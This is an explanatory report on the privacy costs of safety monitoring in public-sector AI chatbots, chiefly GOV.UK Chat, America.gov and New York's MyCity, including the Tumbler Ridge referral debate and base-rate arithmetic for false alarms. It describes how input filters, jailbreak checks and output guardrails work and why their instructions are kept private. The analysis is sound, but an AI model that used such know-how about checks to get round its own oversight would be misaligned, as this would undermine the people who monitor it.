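# Privacy Costs of Safety Monitoring in Public-Sector AI Services

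## How a government AI service is monitored

Safety monitoring means checking how an AI service is used, either automatically or by people, to find harmful requests, harmful answers or faults. Governments need it because they now let the public question large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, which writes text in reply to text. People ask about tax, benefits, visas and illness, and they often have to explain their circumstances to get a useful answer. Anyone who checks these conversations for a rare attack or a wrong answer therefore also sees other people's personal details.

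How much the people monitoring a government AI service see depends on details users rarely hear about, such as whether the service checks a question before or after storing it in a database, and which staff can open that database.

### Two public services, and the tools that staff use

The UK's GOV.UK Chat answers questions inside the GOV.UK phone app, using only the guidance on the government's website. The Government Digital Service (GDS), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, builds and runs it. GDS had a prototype in July 2023 and then ran two public pilots. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (GDS, 2026) reports that 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a web version, and 641 people asked 2,670 in the app. GDS opened the service quietly to all app users on 26 March 2026 and launched it officially on 14 May. *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*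 (Trendall, 2026) put the app's registered users at 563,000 that month. *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (GDS, 2026) reports that more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions between the opening and the official launch, most often about tax, driving and transport, and benefits. App users sign in with GOV.UK One Login, the government's account system, and then choose whether to use Chat.

The United States launched America.gov, a website that opens with a chat box, on 29 September 2026. According to Scribner (2026), in *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website*, the General Services Administration (GSA), which supplies federal agencies with buildings and technology, operates the site, and a White House team called the National Design Studio built it on the models Grok and Gemini. Visitors can attach files or speak, and the site's wording invites detail, "right down to your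 dates, state, and circumstances", so they can identify themselves quite thoroughly even though they don't need an account. The White House says that the site aims to preserve personal privacy, but that statement doesn't specify what GSA stores, how long it keeps it or who reads it.

The anonymity may also be temporary. The site's list of coming features, which Scribner quotes, puts forms, applications and renewals "all in one place" by early 2027. At the launch, the president signed an executive order requiring agencies to integrate many of their services with the site, according to Robles (2026), in *White House launches AI-powered 'America.gov' digital front door*. *America.gov Is Anonymous Until It Isn't* (2026), from the small outlet Bureaucracy Times, reports that the order makes Login.gov, the federal sign-in system, the authentication service for America.gov. Mary Bati, the Design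 Studio's top IT official, has called that integration "one of the biggest things" in the second phase, according to FedScoop's *Next up for America.gov?* (2026). Most applications require a name, so once the site handles both questions and applications, GSA will have to decide whether to keep a person's earlier questions separate from their account.

Civil servants have their own AI assistants, which also receive citizens' data. When a caseworker pastes a claimant's letter into a chat window to get a summary, the claimant's details go in with it, and the claimant is unlikely to find out. The US General Services Administration (GSA) offers federal agencies a tool called USAi and has a privacy impact assessment for it, which is a written analysis of the risks. GSA's *USAi Trial Privacy Policy* uses "you" to mean the employee or contractor using the tool, which excludes the claimant whose letter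 is pasted in. In Britain, the Government Digital Service revised the privacy notice for its own staff systems in October 2025 to cover Gemini and Copilot and to explain that it might retain personal data for public inquiries.

### Basic terms and five kinds of monitoring

A log is the stored record of a question, its answer and details such as the time and the account code. Personal data is information about an identified or identifiable person, so a log with no name in it is still personal data if a code in it leads back to somebody's account. Special category data is personal data that European and UK law protects more strictly, such as data about health, religion or ethnic origin. A data controller is the body that decides why and how to process personal data. The *GOV.UK Chat* privacy notice from the Government Digital Service (GDS) lists GDS's parent department as the controller, while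 Amazon and Google are processors, companies that handle the data on the controller's behalf.

Content inspection is monitoring that involves reading the words of a question or answer, as opposed to counts, times or error codes. It includes reading by a program as well as by a clerk.

Monitoring takes five forms, which expose people's information to different degrees. Automatic input checks scan a question before the service answers it, and automatic output checks scan the answer before the user sees it. Human reading means that staff open conversations that software has flagged or that are part of a sample. Aggregate analysis turns many conversations into totals, rates or lists of topics. Sorting questions by subject involves content inspection, but counting error codes does not. Referral to outside authorities means passing a conversation, or facts from it, to a body outside the team that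 runs the service, such as the police, a fraud unit or another department.

### One question through GOV.UK Chat

Suppose someone types into GOV.UK Chat, "I have epilepsy and my employer has cut my hours. Can I claim Universal Credit?" (Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people of working age.) The fullest public description of what happens next is the *GOV.UK Chat* transparency record, a standard form in which UK public bodies describe their algorithmic tools. The Government Digital Service published the record on 7 October 2025 for a four-week test with at most 2,000 people, and the page lists no revision since.

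The privacy notice has changed since October 2025, when its text was for "iOS test users". The Government Digital Service (GDS) landing page for the notice, *GOV.UK Chat*, now describes the feature as available to users of the app. In June 2026, *Self-employed*, an article on the trade site Freelance Informer, quoted the newer text. According to the article, GDS still attaches a code to each user and stores conversations for 12 months. GDS seems to handle data in broadly the same way as it did before the launch, though details such as the model's version may be out of date.

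**Sign-in.** *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026), by the Government Digital Service (GDS), describes three screens that the user passes before the first question, the last of which explains how GDS uses conversation data and frames the user's consent. Under the terms and conditions in GDS's *GOV.UK Chat* (2025), the user also agrees not to enter personal data. Read strictly, that condition rules out the epilepsy question, even though the service exists to answer questions like it. The code from the One Login sign-in links the question to everything else the same person has asked. According to the *GOV.UK One Login privacy notice*, One Login can also check identity by comparing a still from a selfie video with the photo on an identity document.

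The question travels over an encrypted connection to the servers of the Government Digital Service (GDS), where software searches it using regular expressions, which describe patterns in text. For example, a regular expression might treat text with an @ sign in the middle and no spaces as an email address, and 16 digits in a row as a payment card number. GDS says the patterns it looks for include phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers. If the software finds even one match, it rejects the question and tells the user why. No person sees the question at this stage, and a rejected question does not enter the main database. GDS does not state whether the question is recorded elsewhere, such as in a server's error records.

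The epilepsy question gets through the filter because an illness described in ordinary words has no fixed pattern to detect. The Government Digital Service (GDS) acknowledges in the record that personal data can get through. The record is a better guide to the service than the launch post, which describes the system as filtering out "any personal information that may be provided". People who want a problem fixed tend to supply whatever they think will help. In a request for help underneath the GDS post, a member of the public left a name, a passport number and a visa application number, and the numbers now appear there as blanks.

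**Storage.** Once a question passes the pattern check, the service stores it, encrypted, in a database on Amazon's servers before any model assesses it. The log should therefore also contain questions that the service later refuses. Members of the GOV.UK AI team who monitor and analyse the answers can open the log with the right permission. *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025) explains that clearing the chat history removes the user's own access, but the Government Digital Service keeps the server copy for the full 12 months.

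If a member of the public sends a National Insurance number or bank details to the Government Digital Service's human helpdesk, staff delete them immediately and tell the sender, according to the agency's *User support privacy notice*. In the chat, however, any such details that the filter misses stay in the log.

**Classification.** A language model, Claude Sonnet 4 at the time of the record, now reads the question and sorts it by intent. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) gives the examples of greetings, requests for advice and genuine questions that GOV.UK guidance can answer. Sorting lets the service help the user by asking for a clearer question or suggesting another route. It also keeps harmful or irrelevant requests away from the part that writes answers. According to the developers' documentation, *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, a separate model call checks for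 jailbreaks (attempts to trick the system into an inappropriate or harmful response) and returns a pass or a fail.

The Government Digital Service (GDS) counted 508 such attempts in the two pilots, about one for every 52 questions, and reports that its safeguards stopped them all. The count can only include attempts that were detected. GDS also stores the details of individual model responses with the question and answer, so the label the model gave the epilepsy question probably stays in the log too, and would stay just as long if it were wrong.

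**Retrieval and answer.** A second model, Amazon's Titan, converts the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The service uses this list to find passages with a similar meaning in an index of roughly 100,000 GOV.UK pages, from which GDS has removed the types of document likely to contain personal data. Claude then writes an answer from the passages. It also receives the user's earlier messages, including any details they gave several questions ago. The models run inside Amazon accounts that GDS controls, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, has no access to the questions. The service stores the answer with the question in the database.

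**Output check.** Before the user sees the answer, another model call compares it with a numbered list of things it should not contain. The documentation's examples are personal data, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric. The model replies either that the answer is clear or with the numbers of the rules it broke, such as "3, 4". GDS added this check after testers acting as attackers caused failures that GDS did not expect to fix by giving the model better instructions. *Output guardrails* (2024) dates the decision to July 2024. The check covers only the answer, so it does not detect that a question mentioned epilepsy if the answer doesn't mention it.

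The full list of rules is private. GDS has published the program's code but not the instructions to the models. *Open sourcing GOV.UK Chat* explains that GDS's own testing showed the instructions would give an attacker a significant advantage. Withholding them is sensible, but it means outsiders cannot verify what the checks look for, and controls on answers can serve purposes other than safety. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that, soon after its launch, America.gov contradicted the president about the 2020 election and then stopped answering certain political questions, which prompted speculation about interference by the administration.

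**Administrator view.** At this stage, people monitor the service through a separate administration site open only to the AI team. The site displays the system's performance and the quality of its answers, and according to the record it serves to "highlight any malicious usage by users". The support manual, *Support GOV.UK Chat*, describes it more bluntly as a place for the team "to observe user behaviour". The system logs every access to the site, so the team's own use is also recorded.

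In the web pilot, reviewers scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs, about one in every 22 questions. In the smaller app pilot, the Government Digital Service (GDS) reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions, half of all those asked. Human reviewers may not have read them all, because GDS uses automated tools as well as experts to assess answers. Software in the live service now flags possible safety and quality problems for human review. GDS says experts from other departments, as well as its own, have helped to assess the service's output, but the transparency record mentions only the AI team as having access. Both accounts could be accurate if the outside experts see extracts, but a user who had read only the record would expect fewer people to read their questions.

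**Analytics.** GDS analyses questions and answers in BigQuery, Google's system for searching large sets of data. When a user opts out, a developer manually runs a deletion command with that user's ID, as described in *Deleting opted-out end user data in BigQuery*. The command works only if the rows in BigQuery carry an ID, so the totals from this analysis are based on individual conversations that GDS can still link to an ID. For statistics on use of the app as a whole, GDS promises in the *GOV.UK app privacy notice* not to combine them with other data in a way that would directly identify anyone. This promise restricts what staff may do, but it does not remove the ID from the chat records.

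### When a conversation leaves the service

Most questions go no further. Some may, because the Government Digital Service (GDS) will share data where the law requires it, "for example, by court order, or to prevent fraud or other crime". This could mean that GDS shares data only under legal compulsion, which may arise in preventing fraud, or that preventing fraud is reason enough on its own. Freelance Informer wrote that GDS can also share data with other departments to watch for dangerous or malicious use. The October 2025 notice has no such provision, and a second-hand paraphrase is weak evidence that the newer notice does.

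Other services have set different thresholds. HMRC, the UK tax authority, tells users of its app that it may use their data to protect against fraud, and to act if what they write suggests that they or others are at risk of harm. GovGPT, a New Zealand government assistant, is designed to help users directly by offering the emergency number or Lifeline, a telephone support service, when they raise violence or self-harm. The *GovGPT FAQs* also state that the model neither collects nor stores data. That assurance may not cover the whole service, since in GOV.UK Chat a database outside the model stores the data.

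Conversations can also be disclosed for reasons unrelated to safety. The *Privacy policy AI assistant trial* on business.gov.uk warns users that the government may have to release what they type under the Freedom of Information Act.

### What sets a government apart as an observer

Companies also monitor their chatbots, and their records sometimes reach the authorities. *Le chat con le ia non sono molto riservate* (Waldvogel, 2026), an Italian version of a *Washington Post* article, describes the newspaper's search of public records and local news, which found AI chat transcripts in court files at least about ten times in two years. Many came from police searches of users' devices or from the other side in a civil case, but sometimes the AI company had passed suspicious conversations to the police. In each case the state obtained a conversation that had been in private hands, whereas it holds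 conversations with a government service from the start.

People who dislike the terms of one company's chatbot can use another or none, but they can't take a Universal Credit claim to a competitor. This lack of choice matters less for GOV.UK Chat at present, because the service is optional, anyone can read the same guidance on the website, and the government promised in its launch announcement, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support* (2026), that helplines will remain. It will matter more as the chat takes over more of the work. GDS is experimenting with software that completes tasks for users, and eventually wants to hand people over to a department's staff within the same interface. The US administration has more ambitious plans for America.gov, which it wants to be the main portal for federal services, according to Washenko's *There's now an official US government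 AI chatbot* (2026).

The state also holds other records that it can match to a conversation. A company that reads the epilepsy question learns that some customer has epilepsy, but a government could in principle match the question to a tax return, a driving licence and an earlier claim. GOV.UK Chat has no access to what people submit to other government services, such as a passport application. This limits what the assistant can connect, but not what an official with the account code could connect afterwards.

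In the United States, policy has been moving towards connecting government records. The White House's *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos* (2025), an executive order issued in March 2025, aims to remove barriers to sharing data. *White House mandates agencies use Login.gov for public-facing websites* (Robles, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the administration told agencies to use Login.gov on their public websites, though they may also offer commercial sign-in providers. Critics see a single searchable database of everyone being built. *The Dangers of Consolidating All Government Information* (Guariglia and Trujillo, 2025), published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, calls the official justification of efficiency and modernisation dubious. Pell's *Privacy under siege* examines what merging records means for the Privacy Act, the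 main federal law on government records. These changes make it easier to match chatbot questions with other files, though they don't show that anyone has done so.

A government can act on what it learns in ways that a company cannot. While a company can close an account or call the police, a government can also stop a payment, open a tax inquiry, refuse a visa or prosecute. The department that answers a person's question may also be the one that decides their claim. Someone who asks whether cash from a weekend job counts as income may simply want to fill in the form correctly, but a fraud investigator could read the question as an admission. Anyone who suspects this has a good reason not to ask.

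## Deciding which harms the monitoring is for

That reluctance to ask is a harm caused by monitoring, but an assistant that nobody checks also harms people. A private website that gets an employment rule wrong misleads only the people who find the page, while a government assistant can repeat the same mistake to thousands of people who have good reason to trust it. Many of them will discover the mistake only when they are fined or have a claim refused.

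Testing before launch doesn't remove the need for monitoring. The Government Digital Service (GDS) tested GOV.UK Chat's defences against jailbreaks with the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. The system proved resilient overall, but GDS concedes that nobody can guarantee every attempt will fail. GDS used the seven weeks in which the app offered Chat without publicity partly to check that its safety measures worked in real conditions.

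A service also can't count on its users to report problems. A person planning an attack won't report it, and other users may not give feedback either. New York City's MyCity chatbot received more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, but only 70 people rated an answer, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025).

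These are good reasons to monitor, but they require very different amounts of reading of citizens' conversations. A fault in the service recurs, so an assistant that has the rule on tips wrong will give the wrong answer to anyone who asks about it, including a tester. A team can often find such a fault without opening any citizen's conversation. If the team does need to read conversations, a random sample of 300 will almost certainly reveal a fault that spoils one answer in 50.

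Suppose one user in 100,000 writes a threat, in a single conversation. A team that reads a random 1% of conversations has a 99% chance of missing it, and test questions can't reveal it either. To find the threat, the service has to check everyone's conversations, including those of the 99,999 people who threatened nobody.

Sampling works badly for rare faults. An error that affects only self-employed foster carers may never show up in a sample of a few hundred conversations. But a tester can look for it by posing as a self-employed foster carer, which takes less work than reading ten times as many real conversations.

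### Wrong official advice

New York launched the MyCity chatbot in September 2023 to help business owners understand the city's rules. In 2024, reporters from The Markup and THE CITY found errors in its answers by asking their own questions, without seeing anyone else's. The bot told them that employers could take a cut of workers' tips and that shops could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids. It also suggested that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with federal housing vouchers, and it failed to give the correct minimum wage (The Markup, *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot*, 2026).

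The city kept the bot online, but officials added disclaimers, corrected some answers and appeared to narrow the range of questions it would accept. According to The Markup (2024), Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small businesses, had cited an Air Canada chatbot whose wrong answer about refunds led to a lawsuit, and had said that government could not "lose that kind of trust even one time".

The city's Office of Technology and Innovation did get useful information from reading what people typed. In one weekly report it analysed 48 users' questions that the bot should have answered, and found that the bot had failed to answer 23 of them, including five about childcare. But the office's report for August 2025 recorded no inconsistent answers, while the Comptroller's auditors found inconsistency just by repeating questions. The bot at first told them that it had no information on business trash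 disposal, then answered the identical question in detail. Somebody reading a log sees each answer once and can easily miss this kind of fault, which testers can easily find by repeating invented questions.

The wording of those invented questions matters a lot. The bot gave no useful reply to "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old", but gave a detailed one when the auditors changed the ending to "5 year old kid". The auditors warned that such faults may most affect people who have learning disabilities or speak English as a second language. Professional testers tend to write tidy sentences, but they can learn how people actually write from a small set of real questions with the personal details removed, then invent as many variations as they like.

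User ratings are hard to interpret. The office told the auditors that negative feedback came to about 2.25% of all responses. The auditors put it at 71%, because 50 of the 70 people who gave a rating were dissatisfied. Both figures seem to describe the same complaints, since 50 is about 2.3% of 2,200. The office's figure counts everyone who gave no rating as satisfied, while the auditors' figure leaves out this majority, who may have been less annoyed. Neither figure measures accuracy, because a person who receives a confident wrong answer has no reason to press "thumbs down". The office also claimed more than 95% accuracy, but the auditors said the August figure would have been between 84.8% and 92.7% if the office had divided by the number of questions asked. A team can use ratings to decide where to look for problems, but someone has to score a set of answers to estimate the error rate.

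Those answers can come from test questions. GDS keeps a private set of questions with ideal answers, and uses a language model and human reviewers to score GOV.UK Chat's replies for accuracy and completeness. A team can rerun such a set whenever the guidance or the model changes, but it still needs an occasional sample of real conversations, mainly to find subjects that nobody thought to test.

The auditors recommended that people trying to make MyCity's chatbot fail should test it in a structured way. The office replied that it already did this, and supplied a one-page summary of a test from 2023. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the bot "functionally unusable", and by 4 February the city had taken it down. A city law also requires the city to set up an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to handle public complaints about the software that agencies use. It was due by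 June 2026, but City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) found no sign of it in July.

### Attacks on the assistant and leaks of other people's data

Jailbreaks are a mixed case because they exploit a fault in the service, which testers can look for before launch, but the attackers are individuals. Software that stops them has to inspect every question or every answer as it passes through, but it doesn't have to keep the text or know who wrote it. A daily count of failed checks, sorted by the rule broken, would show a wave of attacks. Developers do need the text of a new attack that succeeds, which could justify keeping that text for a short time, but it's hard to see how this justifies keeping everyone else's questions for a year.

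How much harm an attack can do depends on what the assistant can access. GOV.UK Chat has no access to anyone's benefit claim, so a successful jailbreak mostly produces an embarrassing answer on the attacker's screen. The same attack on an assistant that can open case files might expose a stranger's medical history.

The best place to look for such leaks is the material the assistant draws on. GDS uses metadata (labels such as the type of document) to decide which GOV.UK pages to leave out of its index, so a name on a page of a permitted type could get through. Searching the published pages would find such names without reading anything citizens typed.

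For an assistant connected to case files, testers can create records for invented people and try to extract them from a different account. Once the service is live, the operator can detect mismatches by logging which account was signed in and whose file the system opened, without storing any of the conversation. An automatic check on answers is still useful as a last barrier, and it can also run without storing what it checks.

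### Fraud

Detecting fraud is a poor reason to read people's questions. An honest person and a cheat often ask the same question, such as the one about cash from a weekend job. GOV.UK Chat also has no part in deciding claims, so any false statement would come later, on a claim form.

Claim forms provide better evidence of fraud than chat logs do, such as thirty claims that share one bank account or declared earnings that don't match a tax record. Stolen accounts tend to show up in sign-in times and changes of bank details. Banks' legal duty to report suspected money laundering often serves as a model for AI companies. Under that duty, banks have to flag suspicious transactions, which are records of what customers did. A fraud team that also wants chat logs should have to show what the logs would add.

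### Faults in assistants that act for people

An assistant that fills in forms can enter the wrong income, submit an application twice or miss a deadline. A record of the assistant's actions would provide most of the information needed to monitor for these errors. It would list the form, the fields the assistant changed, the time, whether the user confirmed the entry and how the department responded.

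Totals drawn from such records can be enough to point to a fault. MyCity's childcare portal, an ordinary online form, had received 140,760 applications by October 2025, of which 65,369, or 46%, came from people who did not qualify. The New York City Comptroller's auditors suspected that this was partly because there was no basic check on income and children's ages.

An action record shows that the assistant entered £900 but not that the user had said £90. A confirmation screen lets the user catch the error, and the system can record the correction. If users correct the income field far more often than other fields, something is wrong with how the assistant handles income. If this doesn't explain a complaint, staff can ask the user's permission to open that one conversation. The action record is still personal data, and a list of someone's benefit applications reveals a lot about them.

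### The shooting in Tumbler Ridge

None of these substitutes will find a user who intends to kill someone. The strongest recent argument for inspecting everyone's conversations and passing some to the police comes from Canada.

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. The victims were her mother, her 11-year-old half-brother, five students and a teacher. Eleven days later, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

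OpenAI's software had automatically flagged the account. One of the victims' lawsuits gives the reason as "gun violence activity and planning", Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*. Owen and Hayes (2026) told Canadian ministers in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* that there were several flags that month and that employees debated whether to refer the case to the police. OpenAI's head of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote to the government that human reviewers had considered a referral but "did not identify credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for referral. Van Rootselaar then used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police had released her name.

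In thirty complaints filed in September, the victims' lawyers allege instead that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that the department responsible for public relations overruled them. OpenAI calls the claim that its head of global affairs was involved "absolutely false", and no court has settled whether the allegations are true.

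British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called it unacceptable for companies to decide on their own whether to report such concerns. Federal ministers met OpenAI on 24 February and were disappointed, and the justice minister threatened legislation, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, then asked the company to re-examine every message it had flagged in the past year and decide again whether the RCMP should see it (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). Solomon understood that OpenAI had agreed, but a spokesperson did not specifically confirm this to BetaKit (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*).

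OpenAI changed its rules so that reviewers can refer a user who has not named a target, a method or a time. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria the company would report the account it banned in June 2025 if it found it today. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds for flagging accounts. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised to the town.

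British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026), and the province's attorney general asked Ottawa to amend the Criminal Code (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). In October, OpenAI challenged an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the Tumbler Ridge shooting (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*, 2026).

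The case strongly supports automatic scanning of everyone's messages, because without scanning OpenAI would have had nothing to discuss in June 2025. It offers less support for wider inspection, since the scan worked and OpenAI then decided not to refer the account to the police. Reading more people's conversations would not have changed that decision, although closer monitoring might have caught the second account. No one knows whether a police visit eight months earlier would have prevented the killings. O'Leary's letter also gives no figure for the other accounts that reviewers looked at and did not refer, so outsiders can't tell how many harmless people OpenAI will refer to the police under the looser criteria.

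### What privacy advocates reply

Few of the critics say that a company should leave a credible threat unreported. Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, told Global News that the country can protect both people's privacy and their safety from imminent harm if the rules include "appropriate thresholds". In Episode 259 of *The Law Bytes Podcast*, Michael Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, discussed the surveillance risks of reporting chats to the police. He argued for an AI Transparency Act because he thought that neither the planned online harms law nor existing models of AI regulation suited the problem.

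The government's bill, C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, is closer to requiring transparency than to compulsory reporting. Under the text published by the Parliament of Canada, when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, a chatbot must immediately break off the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. Companies must also submit a safety plan that sets out their criteria, "if any", for notifying the police and how many times they did so. The chatbot provisions contain no duty to notify the police, though regulations could add further measures. This leaves a large gap. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) criticises the government for leaving dozens of key issues to regulations.

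Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* predicts that companies facing large penalties will send the police "false positives", conversations that were harmless, giving officers private messages they would otherwise need a judge's permission to obtain. Giansante's *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap* predicts, by contrast, that companies that set their own thresholds will lean towards doing nothing. Both predictions are about incentives, and both could be right for different companies or different penalties. The bill was still before a parliamentary committee in early December 2026, where the minister responsible had cited Tumbler Ridge in its defence, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

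### Whether a public service has the same duty

It isn't clear whether C-34 would apply to a government assistant. According to Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance*, the bill's definition of a chatbot service excludes systems that serve only purposes listed in regulations. Whether the bill applies may therefore depend on a list the government hasn't written yet.

People hold long, open-ended conversations with ChatGPT about anything, while a benefits assistant answers short questions from official guidance. Very few people are likely to plan a shooting in a benefits chat, and the rarer the threat, the larger the share of flags that will be false alarms. But someone who has lost their income may well tell a benefits assistant that they can't go on. The right response is usually immediate help, such as GovGPT's offer of a helpline, and software can provide that without storing the message or showing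 it to staff.

Referring a user to the police is also different when the state runs the service. OpenAI can refuse a police request or make the police go to court, but when a government department runs the assistant, one part of government decides whether to tell another. When users sign in with a verified identity, a banned user can't return as easily as Van Rootselaar did, but a mistaken referral gives the police a named person to pursue.

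Giansante supports a legal duty to report by comparing AI companies with banks and with health professionals, but the two comparisons lead to different duties. Banks have to search their customers' transactions for signs of crime. A doctor has to act on a serious threat that a patient makes in the consulting room, but nobody expects the doctor to listen in on every patient to find one. A benefits assistant is closer to the doctor, because people have to disclose private facts to get help from it. If staff who are checking the quality of answers come across a credible threat to someone's life, they should pass it on, under criteria the service has published beforehand. That doesn't mean the service should search every conversation for people to report. This approach will miss some threats that a full search would have caught, and the service's managers should say so before it opens.

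## Estimating the cost to people who did nothing wrong

Searching every conversation for threats burdens everyone who didn't make one. Software may flag a harmless question, and a staff member may then read it or act on it. Other people may not ask at all because they suspect this could happen. A team can estimate the number of mistaken flags fairly well before launch, but the questions people decided not to type are much harder to count because they leave no record.

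### Why a good detector can be wrong almost every time

A false alarm is a flag on a conversation that was harmless. To predict how many there will be, a team needs three rates. The base rate (b) is the share of all conversations that are truly of the kind the service is looking for. The detection rate (d) is the share of those conversations that the software flags. The false-alarm rate (f) is the share of harmless conversations that it flags by mistake. Together they determine the precision, which is the share of flagged conversations that are truly of the kind the service is looking for:

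precision = b·d / (b·d + (1 − b)·f)

Here b·d is the share of all conversations that the software flags correctly, and (1 − b)·f is the share that it flags by mistake.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government assistant receives 1,000,000 questions a month and one in 50,000 is dangerous, which makes 20. The detector catches 90% of the dangerous questions and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. It therefore flags 18 dangerous questions and about 5,000 harmless ones, a precision of 0.36%. Staff would open about 279 flagged questions for each dangerous one they found. The supplier could still truthfully advertise the detector as 99.5% accurate, since it classifies 99.5% of all questions correctly.

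The team can improve on this by finding a detector with a lower false-alarm rate, or by running another automatic check on the flagged questions before anyone reads them. The last row of the table assumes such a check, which keeps 90% of the true flags and only 2% of the false ones.

| Detector | Dangerous questions flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate of 0.5% | 18 | about 5,000 | 0.36% |
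| False-alarm rate of 0.05% | 18 | about 500 | 3.5% |
| False-alarm rate of 0.5%, then a second check | about 16 | about 100 | 14% |

The second check spares about 4,900 people a month from having a stranger read their question, but it also means missing about two more dangerous questions. The 2% is an optimistic assumption, because the harmless questions that reach the second check are the ones the first check got wrong, and if both checks rely on similar models, they will tend to make the same mistakes. A team should therefore measure the second check on flagged questions, since results on ordinary traffic will overstate its accuracy.

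Improving the detection rate barely raises precision. A detector that caught all 20 dangerous questions would raise precision only from 0.36% to 0.4%. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 18 in a million.

The base rate matters just as much. If the same detector looked for something that occurs in one question in 1,000, as serious distress might, its precision would be about 15%. A supplier's precision figure therefore means little unless the supplier also says how common the harm was in its test data.

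Published error rates suggest that the invented ones are reasonable. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, describes software that screens conversations with Claude for help with making chemical, biological and similar weapons. The software blocked more than 95% of a set of artificial jailbreak attempts and raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), by Cunningham and colleagues, reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on ordinary traffic for a system in which a first check, which uses little computation, passes only suspicious exchanges to a second that uses more. Almost all ordinary traffic is harmless, so these figures are close to false-alarm rates. The rate may be higher for a detector that looks for threats in a benefits chat, because many people who have waited weeks for a payment say they could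 kill someone without meaning it, while harmless conversations rarely mention nerve agents.

The rates above are per question, and people ask more than one. In its first weeks in the app, GOV.UK Chat received about two questions per user. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, someone who asks two questions has a 1% chance of a mistaken flag. Someone with a complicated claim who asks ten questions a month has a 45% chance of at least one mistaken flag over a year, if errors occur at random.

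False positives won't be spread randomly across users. A detector reacts to words about violence, self-harm, drugs and abuse, and the people who use those words in a benefits chat include victims of violence, patients, and parents asking on behalf of a child. Their questions are also among those they would least like a stranger to read.

Staff costs won't necessarily limit the monitoring either. If a reviewer needs three minutes for each flagged question, reviewing 5,000 a month takes about 250 hours, which is less than two full-time jobs. A large department could easily pay for that, and its budget wouldn't include the loss of privacy for the 5,000 people whose questions it reads.

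### What happened in schools that scan pupils' writing

Roughly 1,500 American public school districts, with about six million pupils, already use monitoring software from a company called Gaggle, according to *'Why does my boyfriend hit me?'* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025), an investigation by the Seattle Times and the Associated Press. The software scans what pupils search for or write on a school laptop or through a school account, at any hour. When it detects a possible sign of trouble, it sends a screenshot to Gaggle's reviewers, who alert the school if they think it could be serious. If they see imminent danger, they phone school officials, and in rare cases when nobody answers, they may ask the police to check on the pupil.

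The best figures on false alarms come from Lawrence, Kansas. The school district bought Gaggle in 2023 at a cost of $162,000 over three years (The Lawrence Times, *Lawrence schools no longer using Gaggle*, 2025), and the Associated Press later obtained its data through a public records request. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports that Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, and that school officials judged almost two-thirds of them non-issues. More than 200 of the false alarms came from homework. The software flagged one pupil, Natasha Torkzaban, for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". It also mistook photography students' work for nudity and deleted the pictures from their school accounts. The students had to show the principal's office their own copies to prove the mistake. The district later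 adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts.

Lawrence's precision was therefore a little over one-third, far better than the 14% in the invented example, partly because Gaggle's reviewers had discarded some mistakes before the school saw the flags. The base rate is also higher because, according to Lawrence Public Schools, the software looks for depression, substance abuse and cyberbullying as well as credible threats of violence. The first three are common among teenagers. A government service that looks only for plans to kill should expect lower precision.

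Two-thirds of the Lawrence alerts were false, but this is not the false-alarm rate, which is the share of all harmless writing scanned that the software flagged. The Lawrence figures don't include the total amount of harmless writing, so they can't be used to calculate that rate. They also don't show how many pupils in danger the software missed. Lurye found that companies don't disclose even the share of alerts that are false, so the public can learn it only where a school keeps its own count.

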